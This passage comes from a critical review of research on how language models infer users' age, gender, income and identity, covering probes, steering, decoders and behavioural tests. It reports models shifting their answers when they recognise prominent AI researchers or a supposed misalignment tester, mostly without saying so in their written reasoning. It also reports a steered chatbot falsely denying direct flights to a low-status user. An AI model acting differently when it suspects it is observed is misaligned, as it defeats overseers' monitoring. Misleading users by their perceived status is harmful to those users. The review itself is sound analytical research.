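For the gender reading probe, this fraction is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter, but the two-point difference amounts to only about ten conversations in a test set of 480. With such a small denominator, the fraction is unstable (for education it is negative), and Garg recommends comparing the raw accuracies here.

He then gave a classifier only the user's messages. It did as well as one given the whole conversation, with accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98, so its success did not depend on the assistant's replies. Accuracy depended more on which language model had written the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data has no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.) He infers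 that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's style of role-play.

That inference looks doubtful for gender. A classifier trained and tested entirely on Llama-2-Chat conversations reached only 0.77, compared with 0.76 when moving from one generator to the other. The move therefore made almost no difference, and Llama-2-Chat's men and women were simply harder to tell apart. The same comparison gives 0.93 against 0.88 for age and 0.97 against 0.90 for status, which does fit Garg's explanation. The accuracy of the activation probes on the same move would be more informative. If they had stayed at 0.95 while the word counts dropped to 0.76, they would have found something that the word counts miss. Garg has no published probe scores to compare with these.

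Garg is right to limit his conclusion. The published accuracies cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, but they do not show that it lacks one. When GPT-3.5 is asked to play a child and make it obvious, it produces text in which it is obvious, and a network with an excellent model of its users would also score no higher than 0.98. Garg writes that a proper test would need data in which the wording does not cue the attribute. Taken literally, this is impossible, because the network has only the wording to go on. Researchers need text in which finding the cue takes knowledge or inference that a word-counting classifier could not have learned from its training examples.

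Probes for other properties have passed tests of that kind. Garg re-examined probes that other researchers had trained on Llama-2 to tell true statements from false ones. On statements about which of two numbers is larger, a classifier that used only word counts scored 0.97 to 0.99, which left a probe almost no room to do better. But when he trained that classifier on the number statements and tested it on translations between Spanish and English, it scored 0.49, about chance, while the published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer. The words in "fifty-one is larger than forty-two" don't help a classifier judge whether a Spanish word means "horse". The high word-count score on the number statements therefore wasn't evidence about whether the network represents truth, and testing that required a change of subject.

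### From stock sentences to ordinary conversation

Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes for user attributes transfer between messages with explicit declarations and natural conversations. For each value of 13 attributes, they wrote four short declarations, such as "I don't have much money" for low income, and placed them before everyday instructions. In one message, the user declares a lack of money and then asks why filing an income tax return is mandatory. They trained probes on the activations from about 15,000 such messages, then tested them on further messages of the same kind and on natural conversations. They also trained probes on natural conversations and tested them on the constructed messages. The scores are macro-F1, for which guessing gives about 0.34.

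| Model | Explicit cues → explicit cues | Explicit cues → natural | Natural → natural | Natural → explicit cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The test messages contained new instructions but the same four declarations per value as the training messages, so the probe could have scored 0.99 by recognising a few dozen familiar sentences. On natural conversations, it did little better than guessing.

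However, the fall to 0.43 may come partly from the change in text and partly from a change in labels. The artificial messages are labeled with what the user stated, while the natural conversations, where the user's income is unknown, are labeled with the model's own multiple-choice answers. The test therefore compares a probe for stated facts with the model's answers about people who stated nothing. Probes trained on natural conversations have an advantage because they learned from such answers.

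Class proportions could also lower the score, because the declarations are spread fairly evenly over the values while the natural labels are lopsided. But they don't explain the whole drop, because a measure they don't affect, AUC, also fell, from 1.00 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC depends only on whether the probe ranks conversations with a given value above those without it.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that synthetic cues can induce representations that differ from those in natural conversation. This is at least a practical reason not to trust a probe on users who don't state their traits if it was trained only on users who do. The warning applies to many probes in this field, whose training data consists of explicit self-descriptions or exaggerated stereotypes.

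The results in the last column are more encouraging. Probes trained on ordinary conversations and the model's own answers about them could read the artificial declarations fairly well, at 0.72 on Llama, without training on any. "I don't have much money" seems to have something in common with whatever makes the model rate an ordinary user as poor. It is unclear whether that is a belief or a shared vocabulary about cheapness, because the researchers compared their probes with random vectors and not with a text-only classifier trained on the same conversations and tested on the same declarations.

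### Asking the model instead

A developer could reasonably ask the assistant what it thinks of the user instead of taking these readings. Choi and colleagues compared the two approaches on the real conversations in PRISM, asking the question both in free form ("What gender do you think I am?") and as multiple choice.

| Model | Target | Decoder | Direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | gender stated in the survey | 61% | 56% |
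| Llama-3.1-8B | the model's revealed belief | 73% | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | gender stated in the survey | 47% | 26% free form, 6% multiple choice |

Asking the 8B model directly worked nearly as well as decoding. Direct questions often did well in the other tests too, and the decoder's advantage was mostly limited to gender. Choi and colleagues suggest that gender is more controversial to state openly, and that the small model may not have learned to refuse.

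On the larger model, the decoder gets the user's gender right 47% of the time, compared with 6% for direct questions. But guessing at random between male and female would do about as well as the decoder, so the comparison mainly shows how badly the questions failed. Ignorance can't explain the 6%, because a model that picked blindly would be right about a third of the time even if non-binary were a third option. The model seems to have been avoiding "male" and "female", probably because of its training. Choi and colleagues conclude that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models and one attribute are weak evidence of a trend.

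The 8B decoder matched the assistant's revealed beliefs more closely than it matched the survey answers. This is some evidence that it detected more than wording, because a decoder that relied only on how men and women tend to write should have done best on the survey answers. A linear probe trained on those answers also predicted the revealed beliefs less well than the decoder did, which is a reason for caution about the usual practice of training probes on true labels. Still, the decoder began as a copy of the assistant and presumably shares its stereotypes, so it might have made the same errors from the topic alone. A text-only classifier trained on the revealed beliefs would help settle this, but every method that Choi and colleagues compared with their decoder relies on the assistant or its activations.

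Transluce has since moved to cases where the right answer is known. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a decoder that did better than both direct prompting and an ordinary LatentQA decoder on tasks such as detecting secret hints and implanted concepts. These tasks don't involve user attributes, but researchers can score them without having to decide what the model really believed.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports a smaller experiment with a sharper contrast between probe readings and the model's own answers. The paper trained age probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, using 600 of the dashboard group's conversations, and some of the probes reached 95% accuracy. But when the model was asked which age group the user belonged to, "out of child, adolescent, adult, older adult", it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the user's age.

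To test whether the model could use the user's age group without naming it, the author gave each group a code word of six random characters and told the model to include the one that matched the user. As before, accuracy was low and was highest for children. Pushing the activations towards the user's true age group improved both results, and pushing them away made both worse. The author interprets this as unlocking knowledge the model already had.

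Much of this has simpler explanations. "Child" was the first option in the question, and when a reply named several groups the author counted the first, so a reply that began by repeating the options would have scored as "child". Steering towards the true group also supplies the answer, since steering towards "adult" should produce more mentions of adults whether or not the model had inferred that the user was one. The conversations also came from GPT-3.5, and Garg's word counts reach 0.98 for age on conversations from that model. The gap between 95% and the model's poor answers may therefore arise because a trained classifier can identify the user's group from the text, while the small model never formed a belief about the user.

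The same study shows how closely an age probe can track the user's vocabulary. "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activated the child direction, a request for things to do in retirement activated the older-adult direction, and removing words suggested that the nouns were the cause. A good control would be a grandmother shopping for a birthday present, who might mention dinosaurs and candy too. One commenter worried that the topics and the added sentence, "I think the age of this user is", were leaking the answer to the probe, and asked for results on conversations from outside the training data.

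A model's answers can still be much less accurate than probes of its activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models whether a human or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers did not, and often rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI ones. A bias toward answering "human" could not alone cause that reversal, because it would shift the ratings of all texts alike. On average, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant made the answers worse at telling the two kinds apart, but it improved answers on a different task, judging negated statements true or false.

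A wrong answer to "how old am I?" doesn't prove that the network has no estimate of the user's age, and the next version of the model may answer better or worse without having learned anything about age. But an accurate probe for age doesn't prove that the network has inferred it, because the activations can contain the information without the network having drawn the conclusion. The same objection applies to an accurate probe on Laubrock's human and AI texts, which word counts also separated.

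Waiting for the model to mention the user unprompted works no better. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 people. The models behaved slightly differently for well-known AI researchers. For instance, they reported on average 1.4 percentage points less confidence that they would act as they had said. When asked what it knew about the user and given a name and professional background, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled specific achievements for 61 to 71% of the famous people. Yet when the models weren't asked, their visible reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials.

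### Replies in defence of probing

The dashboard group's own argument, that accuracy rises with layer depth, is weak for the reading probes. These probes read the activations at the last word of an added sentence, which is always "is". Before the first layer, these activations are the same for every user, so a probe can score above chance only once the layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if the network only collected words.

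The group also has evidence from real users. When 19 people tried the system in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, the readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns, although nobody had told the participants to make these attributes obvious. But all 19 had at least a college degree, at least 17 were adults under 35, and 11 were women. Answering "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have averaged at least 82%. The probes were built without information about who would take part, so the 78% has some value as evidence, but it cannot show that they distinguished one user from another.

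The probes' mistakes are stronger evidence of a belief about the user. One man who had not mentioned his gender found that the dashboard classified him as female and that the assistant kept suggesting dresses. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the reading was wrong about the person but matched what the assistant did, as we would expect if the model held a belief about the user. These cases are anecdotes, though, and the assistant's own words may explain some of the readings. Once it has suggested a dress, the word "dress" is in the conversation, and the next reading may simply reflect that. To rule this out, researchers would have to record the reading before the assistant's first gendered suggestion and count how often it predicted what came next.

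Defenders can also argue that a probe may fail because its labels don't match the categories the network uses. Garg's reanalysis gives an example from Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the 0.80 that a classifier could reach from the moves without working out which discs had been flipped. With the labels changed to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", a linear probe on the same network scored 0.99, against 0.81 for the classifier. The network was tracking the board from the point of view of the player to move. A chat model might likewise have no direction for "upper socioeconomic status" but a good one for "will not mind the price", and a probe for the first would not show whether it had the second.

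A more basic reply is that a user model is supposed to infer things from wording. People also judge strangers by their vocabulary, and we still count those judgments as opinions about the strangers. This seems right, so "belief or wording" is a poor way to put the choice. It is more useful to ask whether a reading depends on particular words or on the kind of person the evidence points to. In the second case, the reading should stay the same when different evidence points to the same kind of person, and change when the same words come from somebody else. The Rolls-Royce sentences test whether the reading changes with the owner. To test whether it stays the same across different evidence, researchers need to train on some topics and test on others.

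*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) shows how to do this for the model's own preferences between tasks. Its baseline, which is harder to beat than word counts, is a linear probe on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers and would capture that a Rolls-Royce is expensive. The researchers trained this baseline and a probe of the model's activations on 13 topics, tested them on a fourteenth, and repeated this until each topic had been left out once. The activation probe beat the baseline on familiar topics in both models studied, and its lead grew on the topics left out. An equivalent test for age would train the probes on conversations about school, hobbies and pensions, then test them on questions about getting a wine stain out of a carpet.

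A probe that kept its lead there would have found something the network had inferred about its users. To show that the assistant's answers depend on that inference, researchers would still have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

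## Does the inferred user change what the assistant says?

A probe may be able to read a user's gender while the assistant explains why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The explanation should be the same for men and women, and if it is, the network had the information and did not use it. This can also happen with questions where gender might matter, because the later layers may not pick up the direction that the probe reads. Each of them multiplies the activations *h* by its own weights *W*. If the probe reads gender along a direction *v*, and *Wv* = 0 in every later layer, then

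*W*(*h* + *αv*) = *Wh*

whatever the value of *α*, leaving aside a step that rescales the activations. The probe could be perfectly accurate and the answer still would not depend on gender.

If an inference about the user affects the answer, then editing the model's activations to change that inference should change the answer to match. The answer should also change more than it does after a random edit of the same size, since any large edit can disrupt a network. The edit should leave other inferences unchanged. Otherwise, an edit meant to change the user's inferred income may have affected the answer by making the user seem older.

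### Adding a direction

The usual edit is steering, *h′* = *h* + *αv*. Suppose that activations were lists of three numbers instead of 4,096. In conversations with low-income users they average (1, 0, 2), and in conversations with high-income users (4, 4, 2). The difference, (3, 4, 0), has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a direction of length 1, *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A user now asks which laptop to buy, and the activations at the end of the message are *h* = (1.5, 0.5, 3). With a strength of *α* = 4,

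*h′* = (1.5, 0.5, 3) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3.9, 3.7, 3).

The remaining layers then use *h′* in place of *h*. The user's position along *v*, the weighted sum *h·v*, has gone from 1.3 to 5.3. The average is 0.6 for low-income users and 5.6 for high-income users, so the activations now look like those of a high-income user. The third number, which might represent that the question is about laptops, has not changed. If the assistant now recommends a more expensive laptop, its answer depends on something along *v*.

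For comparison, the researcher adds a random direction at the same strength. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to *v*, so a push of length 4 typically moves the position along *v* by only about 4/64, or 0.06. This barely changes the inferred income, so it measures how much answers change from disturbance alone. A push along another meaningful direction is a stricter comparison, because networks may be more sensitive to meaningful directions than to random ones. Holmov and colleagues used gender for this comparison when they steered inferred intent to see whether a model would still decline harmful requests.

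### Hairstyles, cars and flights to Hawaii

For *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, the researchers wrote 30 questions per user attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had Llama-2-Chat-13B answer each question twice, pushing its activations towards opposite kinds of user. They applied the push at every new token, with a strength of 8, in the 20th to 29th layers. GPT-4 then saw both answers in random order and chose the one better suited to, say, a female user.

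| Attribute | Users contrasted | Correct with control probes | Correct with reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | older adult, adolescent | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Gender | female, male | 28 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Education | college and beyond, some schooling | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Socioeconomic status | upper, lower | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

Guessing would give about 15. The results include no random-vector control, but the paired design already addresses that concern, because random disturbance would not make GPT-4 more likely to pick the "female" answer as the more female one. The design does not rule out leakage between attributes, and nobody checked whether the push towards high status also made the user seem older or more educated.

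When the researchers set the user's inferred education low, the chatbot explained DNA by comparing it to a book of instructions for building a living thing. As they pushed the inferred status higher, it suggested increasingly expensive cars and New York apartments. When a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers pushed the inferred status lower, it falsely said there were no direct flights, which goes beyond ordinary personalization such as recommending a cheaper flight.

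With pushes of the same length, the control probes produced 117 correct pairs out of 120 and the reading probes produced 105, even though the reading probes were slightly better at classifying users. The two kinds of probe also affected tone differently. When a user asked for car recommendations, steering towards high status with the reading probe brought in luxury brands but left the original greeting. With the control probe, the chatbot also opened with "Good day to you, sir/madam!"

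The dashboard group suggests two explanations. The first is that the control probes learned from users making many different requests, while the reading probes learned only from the task of naming the attribute. This suits the control probes to the push, which also happens while the network is answering a request. The second is that the reading probe's direction moves the activations outside the range that real conversations produce.

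The best direction for telling users apart can be a bad one to push along, as a small invented example shows. Suppose two groups of users differ by 3 on one number, which has a standard deviation of 3, and by 1 on another, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. The second number separates the groups better, since they are two standard deviations apart on it and only one on the first. If the two numbers vary independently, a standard linear classifier weights each by its difference divided by its variance, which gives 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 1/0.25 = 4. A push of length 4 along those weights changes almost only the second number, moving it about eight standard deviations, to a value no real user would have. A push of the same length along the difference between the group averages moves the two numbers by about 1.3 and 2.5 standard deviations.

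### Flip rates and leakage

Holmov and colleagues steered with the 128-number user vector from Belief Self-Distillation. For a change such as male to female, they subtracted the average vector of users whom the model took to be male from the average of those it took to be female. They scaled the difference to length 1 and used the learned write map *B* to add it to the activations:

*h′* = *h* + *αB*Δ*v*.

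They did this for 86 pairs of values, with 50 conversations per pair. After each push, they repeated the multiple-choice questions about the user and counted how many answers flipped. They did the same with the difference between average full activations, and with random vectors.

| Model | User vector | Full activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
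| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Without the random column, Qwen's 38% would look like a moderate success, but more than a quarter of its answers flip after a random push. A stricter comparison set each method against the best of three random pushes of equal size, which it should beat a quarter of the time by chance. The user vector won in 18 of 20 settings on Llama and 15 of 20 on both Qwen and OLMo. Steering with the full activations won in 11 settings on Llama, 10 on Qwen and 8 on OLMo, and the OLMo result is within the range of chance.

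The gap between 78% and 21% on Llama may overstate the advance in steering, because *B* was trained to make a copy of the model give particular answers to these same questions, while the difference of averages had no such training. Holmov and colleagues did show that *B* itself matters. When they kept the user vector and replaced *B* with a random map of the same shape, *B* did better than the random map for 85 of the 86 pairs on Llama, 62 on Qwen and 71 on OLMo.

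The pushes could also be very large. On Llama, the researchers added vectors 0.16 to 1.91 times as long as the typical activation. For each pair, they reported the strength that flipped the most answers while leaving no more than 15% of conversations without a usable answer. A flip at the highest strengths shows that the network can respond to this direction, but not how much the direction matters in an ordinary conversation.

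On Llama, the steering also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about the 12 other attributes. That is about half the rate for the target attribute and nearly three times the 13% rate at which random vectors flipped answers about the target. Some of this movement may be reasonable, since learning that a user is rich should also raise the estimate of their education. Some of the steering vectors also point in nearly the same direction. Those for moving from adversarial to benign intent, from sceptical to trusting, from low to high tolerance of AI errors and from hostile to conversational style have a mean cosine similarity of 0.91, so a push along one of them goes about 91% as far along another. Judging how much of the 37% is a fault would require knowing how strongly the model's answers about these attributes correlate across unedited conversations.

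Success also varied by attribute. Trust in AI and tolerance of its errors flipped 86 to 100% of the time in all three models, while the user's continent flipped 75% of the time on Llama, 32% on OLMo and 18% on Qwen. Continent has six possible values, and a single straight line between two averages may poorly describe how a network represents geography.

All these figures are for self-reports. For ordinary answers, Holmov and colleagues give only examples, such as a story whose protagonist changes gender, a different film recommendation, and cheaper travel suggestions after income changes from middle to low.

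### Good readers that steer badly

Choi and colleagues measured the effect on something closer to an ordinary answer, a made-up Wikipedia-style fact box about the user. To make the assistant treat a Swiss user as Lebanese, they wrote ten questions and answers in which the user is Lebanese. Their decoder has no single direction *v* to add, so they adjusted the assistant's activations in 20 small steps, each in the direction that made the decoder more likely to give those answers. They then put the adjusted activations back into the assistant and checked which country appeared in the fact box. The dataset has 62 countries, so a random disturbance would seldom produce Lebanon.

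One of their decoders reads a single middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and another reads every layer. The two identified user attributes about equally well. Steering through the all-layer decoder usually changed the fact box as intended, while steering through the one-layer decoder mostly failed, even though that decoder's reading had changed to the new value. Other variants show the same split between identifying attributes and steering.

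| Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B | Reading | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | good | good for most pairs of values |
| One middle layer | about as good | poor |
| All layers, reading the inputs to attention (keys and values) | about as good | poor |
| All layers, trained on general data not specific to users | nearly perfect on self-descriptions | clearly worse |
| All layers, trained without filtering for revealed beliefs | similar or worse | almost unchanged |

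The fourth row is the most informative because the researchers tested steering on those same self-descriptions. The decoder that read them almost perfectly was worse at changing the answers than one that read them less accurately. In the last row, worse training data made reading less accurate but did not affect steering.

The failures probably occur because the 20 steps can make any change that alters the decoder's answer, and some of those changes may involve patterns that the assistant doesn't use. Even the all-layer decoder's reading switched almost at once, while the assistant's answers changed more gradually. During the steering, this decoder's reading also matched the assistant's behaviour less closely for attributes other than gender. A developer who used the decoder to check whether an edit had worked could conclude too early that it had.

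### A few neurons for a country

Steering can also start from the network's own parts. Besides attention, each layer contains neurons, units that compute one number each and add a fixed pattern, scaled by that number, to the activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 in every layer, or about 459,000 in total. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score a neuron's contribution to an output by multiplying its value *a* by the slope of the output score *m*:

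contribution = *a* × ∂*m*/∂*a*.

A neuron with a value of 2 and a slope of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the output. The slopes come from a simplified version of the network that replaces its nonlinear steps with linear approximations. The neurons with the largest contributions, together with the connections between them, form a circuit for that output.

In one example, a user mentions regularly lifting heavy weights at the gym, then asks for a biography fact box. The researchers write the start of the reply up to the gender field, the model fills in "Male", and they trace which neurons led to that word. One neuron in layer 24 contributed an average of about 5% of the output score when the answer was "male" and 1% otherwise, and its contribution perfectly separated the two groups. Some of the other neurons respond to the word "gender" in the fact box, so part of this circuit handles the form rather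 than information about the user. Arora and colleagues also note that the model does not keep its inferences about the user at a fixed token, which is a problem for probes that read only the last token.

Choi and colleagues used this method to find 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea, picking the influential ones from the circuits by hand. They then set each neuron to different fractions, from 0.1 to 0.9, of a value that it would exceed about once in ten million tokens of web text. In one conversation, the user cannot start the day without kimchi stew, and the fact box would normally list their country as South Korea. As the researchers turned up the neurons for France, the probability of "France" rose.

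They changed the neurons only while the network processed the user's message, not while it wrote the country's name. The edit therefore did more than make the word "France" likelier as the network wrote it, since the network had to draw on the altered message to answer. The edit could still have made the network treat the conversation as being about France without making it treat the user as French. Asking the assistant where to renew a passport would help distinguish these explanations.

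Both decoders' readings followed these edits fairly closely, although neither decoder was trained on such edits. The one-layer decoder did as well as the all-layer one, so it can detect a change that the assistant uses, and its weakness is in finding such a change to make.

### Taking an inference away

Adding a direction shows that an answer can depend on it. To show that an answer did depend on it, researchers need to remove something that an ordinary conversation put there. In the three-number example, they would subtract the part of *h* that lies along *v*:

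*h′* = *h* − (*h·v*)*v* = (1.5, 0.5, 3) − 1.3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.72, −0.54, 3).

The position along *v* is now exactly zero, whatever it was before, and everything at right angles to *v* is unchanged.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, used this kind of edit to study film recommendations. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, define implicit personalization as inferring a user's background from implicit cues and tailoring the response to it. A user might mention a Kwanzaa celebration or ask about playground games without stating their race or age. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with such cues and one with neutral details in their place. Both conversations ended with a request for five films. The researchers ran 50 pairs for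 each of nine groups on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

The recommendations changed significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed them in all five models, but cues associated with White users did not change them significantly in any. Because changes were measured relative to neutral text, this may mean that the models' default recommendations already suit the users they take to be White, or that the chosen cues were weak.

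Yan and colleagues then subtracted the activations for the neutral conversation from those for the conversation with cues, at the last token of the film request. The length of this difference correlated with how much the films changed, at up to 0.87 (for Asian cues on Llama-3-8B). For Black cues, with the change measured from the films' plot summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.82 across the five models. For White cues it never exceeded 0.34. The correlations alone don't establish that the activations caused the change, because stronger cues would probably have a larger effect on both the activations and the films.

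The causal evidence comes from removal experiments on the three smaller models. When Yan and colleagues removed the direction associated with a cue during generation, the cue's influence on the films fell, while general benchmark scores stayed largely the same. Removal worked as well as or better than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased the stereotyping. However, removing one attribute's effect while keeping another's worked only for some models and attributes, so leakage is a problem for removal as well as for steering.

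The researchers also looked at conversations with two kinds of cue. The combined difference in activations was close to what the two separate differences would predict, but the films changed 28 to 38% less than the sum of the separate changes. Part of this shortfall may come from the measurement. A list has only five places, and almost any rewording can replace a film, so adding two separate changes counts that background variation twice. A few combinations of cues did interact. In Llama, cueing a Black user instead of a White one raised the share of films stereotyped by race by 26 percentage points (about 1.3 films in a list of five) when the other cues were female, but by only 10 points (half a film) when they were male. An audit that tested race and gender separately would miss this difference.

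When a user has stated who they are, it is clear what the model's picture of them should be corrected to. Neplenbroek and colleagues did this in conversations full of stereotypes about a different group from the user's own. They pushed the model's activations along their probes' weights towards the stated identity, which countered the stereotypes' effect. Like the dashboard group's reading probes, their probes use activations from the end of an added sentence about the user, so probes of this kind can work well enough for steering, even if others steer better.

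### When the model recognises who is asking

These experiments need access to activations, and the researchers ran them on open models much weaker than the leading assistants. With commercial models, outside researchers can only change the text and look at the answers. In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues did this by changing the user's identity while keeping the task the same. They mostly worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which puts a logged-in user's account email into the model's context.

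The 280 identities form four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the US population. The ordinary people serve as a baseline, as random vectors do in steering, by showing how much answers vary between names that are unfamiliar to the model. Comparing the well-known AI people with the invented ones separates the effect of a famous name from the effect of an employer.

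In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what it would do in a dilemma, such as whether to leave out a verified complaint that could ruin a small family restaurant, and then stated how confident it was that it would act that way. In another, it estimated its chance of solving a hard exam question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded other answers from 1 to 10. When the user was one of the well-known AI people rather than an ordinary user, Sonnet 5 was slightly less confident about the dilemmas and 1.5 percentage points less confident about exam questions, and Sonnet 4.6's grades were 0.11 points lower. Sonnet 5 also used its optional written reasoning 4 percentage points more often when asked how confident it was about the dilemmas. The invented colleagues had smaller effects in the same direction, so both name and employer seem to matter.

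The average shifts are too small for any user to notice, but the shifts for particular people are much larger. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the assistant's confidence about dilemmas fell by 5 points, nearly eight standard deviations outside the range for ordinary users. Zhong and colleagues think the pattern is almost certainly an unintended product of training, and they found no evidence that any of the people named had sought it.

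They repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu and DeepSeek. 22 of the models stated lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was significant in 16 of them, and no model stated significantly higher confidence. In a full run on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had the largest overall effect and Askell ranked 45th. The effect is therefore not specific to Claude, but the names that trigger it differ between models.

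This evidence is only about behaviour. Askell's name might also make a model more cautious regardless of who is typing, because it appears in many texts about what language models can and cannot know about themselves. A version of the Rolls-Royce test could help check this by giving the name to a colleague mentioned in the conversation, rather than the user, and seeing whether the model's confidence still falls.

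Most of these shifts would not be visible in the models' written reasoning. In the Askell comparison, older models such as GLM-4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 64% and 30% of their reasoning traces, respectively. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. With reasoning switched off, Sonnet 5's confidence still fell by 1.1 to 1.3 points for well-known AI people, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 with reasoning on, so most of the effect does not depend on written reasoning.

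Confidence also fell when the context described an invented Anthropic employee as someone who tests Claude for misaligned behaviour, sometimes by more than it did for the famous names. But for some of these invented identities, Claude's reasoning mentioned the user in up to 25% of responses and the possibility of a test in up to 48%, and switching reasoning off weakened the effect much more than it did for the famous names. A developer who monitors written reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the influence of a stated job, but very little chance of noticing the influence of a recognised name.

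## How does the internal reading change when the user changes?

Steering changes the model's inference about the user by intervening on the model directly. In an ordinary conversation, the inference can change only in response to the text, for instance when a mother takes over the keyboard from her son. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports what seems to be the only experiment that has tracked a probe's reading through such a change. The experiment probed Llama-3.2-3B for the user's age.

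The author had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, write 96 conversations with five user messages each. The first two messages come from a user in one age group (child, adolescent, adult or older adult) and the last three from a user in another. Each of the 12 ordered pairs of groups has eight conversations, four in which the users announce the change and four in which they don't. In one announced change, a boy who has been asking about dinosaurs says he has to go to bed, and his mother introduces herself in the same message. In one unannounced change, a child asks for a story about a flying brontosaurus, and the next message requests a memo about project deadlines.

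The author added each conversation to the model's input one turn at a time, where a turn is a user message and the assistant's reply. After each turn, a probe at layer 20 of the model's 28 read the user's age group, and the author counted the turns until the probe first picked the new user's group. When the change of user was announced, the probe picked the new group almost immediately. Without an announcement, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's group. Changes to an adolescent registered at once in every conversation, announced or not.

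The author also read four child-to-adult conversations message by message. In the two with an announcement, the probe gave "adult" a high probability as soon as the announcement arrived. In one of the two without an announcement, it switched to "adult" by the new user's second message. In the other, it still indicated "adolescent" at that point, although no adolescent had taken part.

That stray reading suggests a mundane explanation for why the probe detects a change to an adolescent user so quickly. The author found that the activations of the four groups lie roughly in order of age, so a conversation that mixes childish and adult messages may land in the middle. If so, readings would often pass through "adolescent" after a change, and the probe would be right at once whenever the new user was an adolescent. The scoring can't rule this out, because it stops at the first correct reading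 without checking whether the next one is the same. There are also no conversations in which the user stays the same, so the results do not show how often the reading would change anyway.

The announcement "This is his mother" includes the information that the new user is an adult, as well as that the user has changed. A fairer test would be "someone else is using the computer now", after which a sensible estimate of age would become uncertain until the new person had written something.

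Each average comes from 12 conversations, all using synthetic text and testing one attribute in one small model. The probe may be responding only to the wording. The author measured only the probe's readings, so the results don't show whether the assistant's answers adapted to the mother as quickly as the readings did.

### How fast should an estimate change?

A delay after a silent change isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful observer is 98% sure the user is a child, and then messages arrive that are each 20 times as likely to come from an adult as from a child.

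If the observer assumes that users never change, the odds that the user is a child start at 0.98 to 0.02, or 49 to 1. The first message divides the odds by 20, to 2.45 to 1, which is a probability of 0.71. The second message lowers the probability to 0.11, so the observer changes their mind only after the second message.

Now suppose the observer allows a 5% chance, before each message, that a child has handed over to an adult or the reverse. Before reading the first new message, the probability of "child" is already a little lower:

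0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932.

The odds are then 13.7 to 1. A single message divides them by 20, which is enough to bring the probability below one half, to 0.41. If the announcement does not say who the new person is, the observer might go back to even odds, and the first message then lowers the probability to 0.05.

| What the observer assumes | Before the change | After one message | After two messages |
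|---|---|---|---|
| The user never changes | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 5% chance of a change before each message | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| An announcement resets the estimate to 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

The experiment's results fit this pattern, with a short delay after silent changes and almost none after announced ones. But a simple word-counting classifier would also show a short delay after silent changes, because it adds up evidence from the whole conversation and does not account for the possibility that the user might change. The short delay is therefore no evidence that the network represents users as people who can come and go.

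Varying the length of the conversation before the change would help tell the first two rows apart. An observer who assumes that users never change needs ten adult messages to cancel ten equally clear messages from a child. An observer who allows for a 5% chance of change is never more than 95% sure that the next message will come from a child, so one adult message always lowers the probability of "child" to 49% or less, however long the child has been writing. In the Llama experiment, the change always came after two messages. Repeating it with changes after two, ten and thirty messages would show whether the delay grows with the length of the earlier conversation.

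### From readings to an alarm

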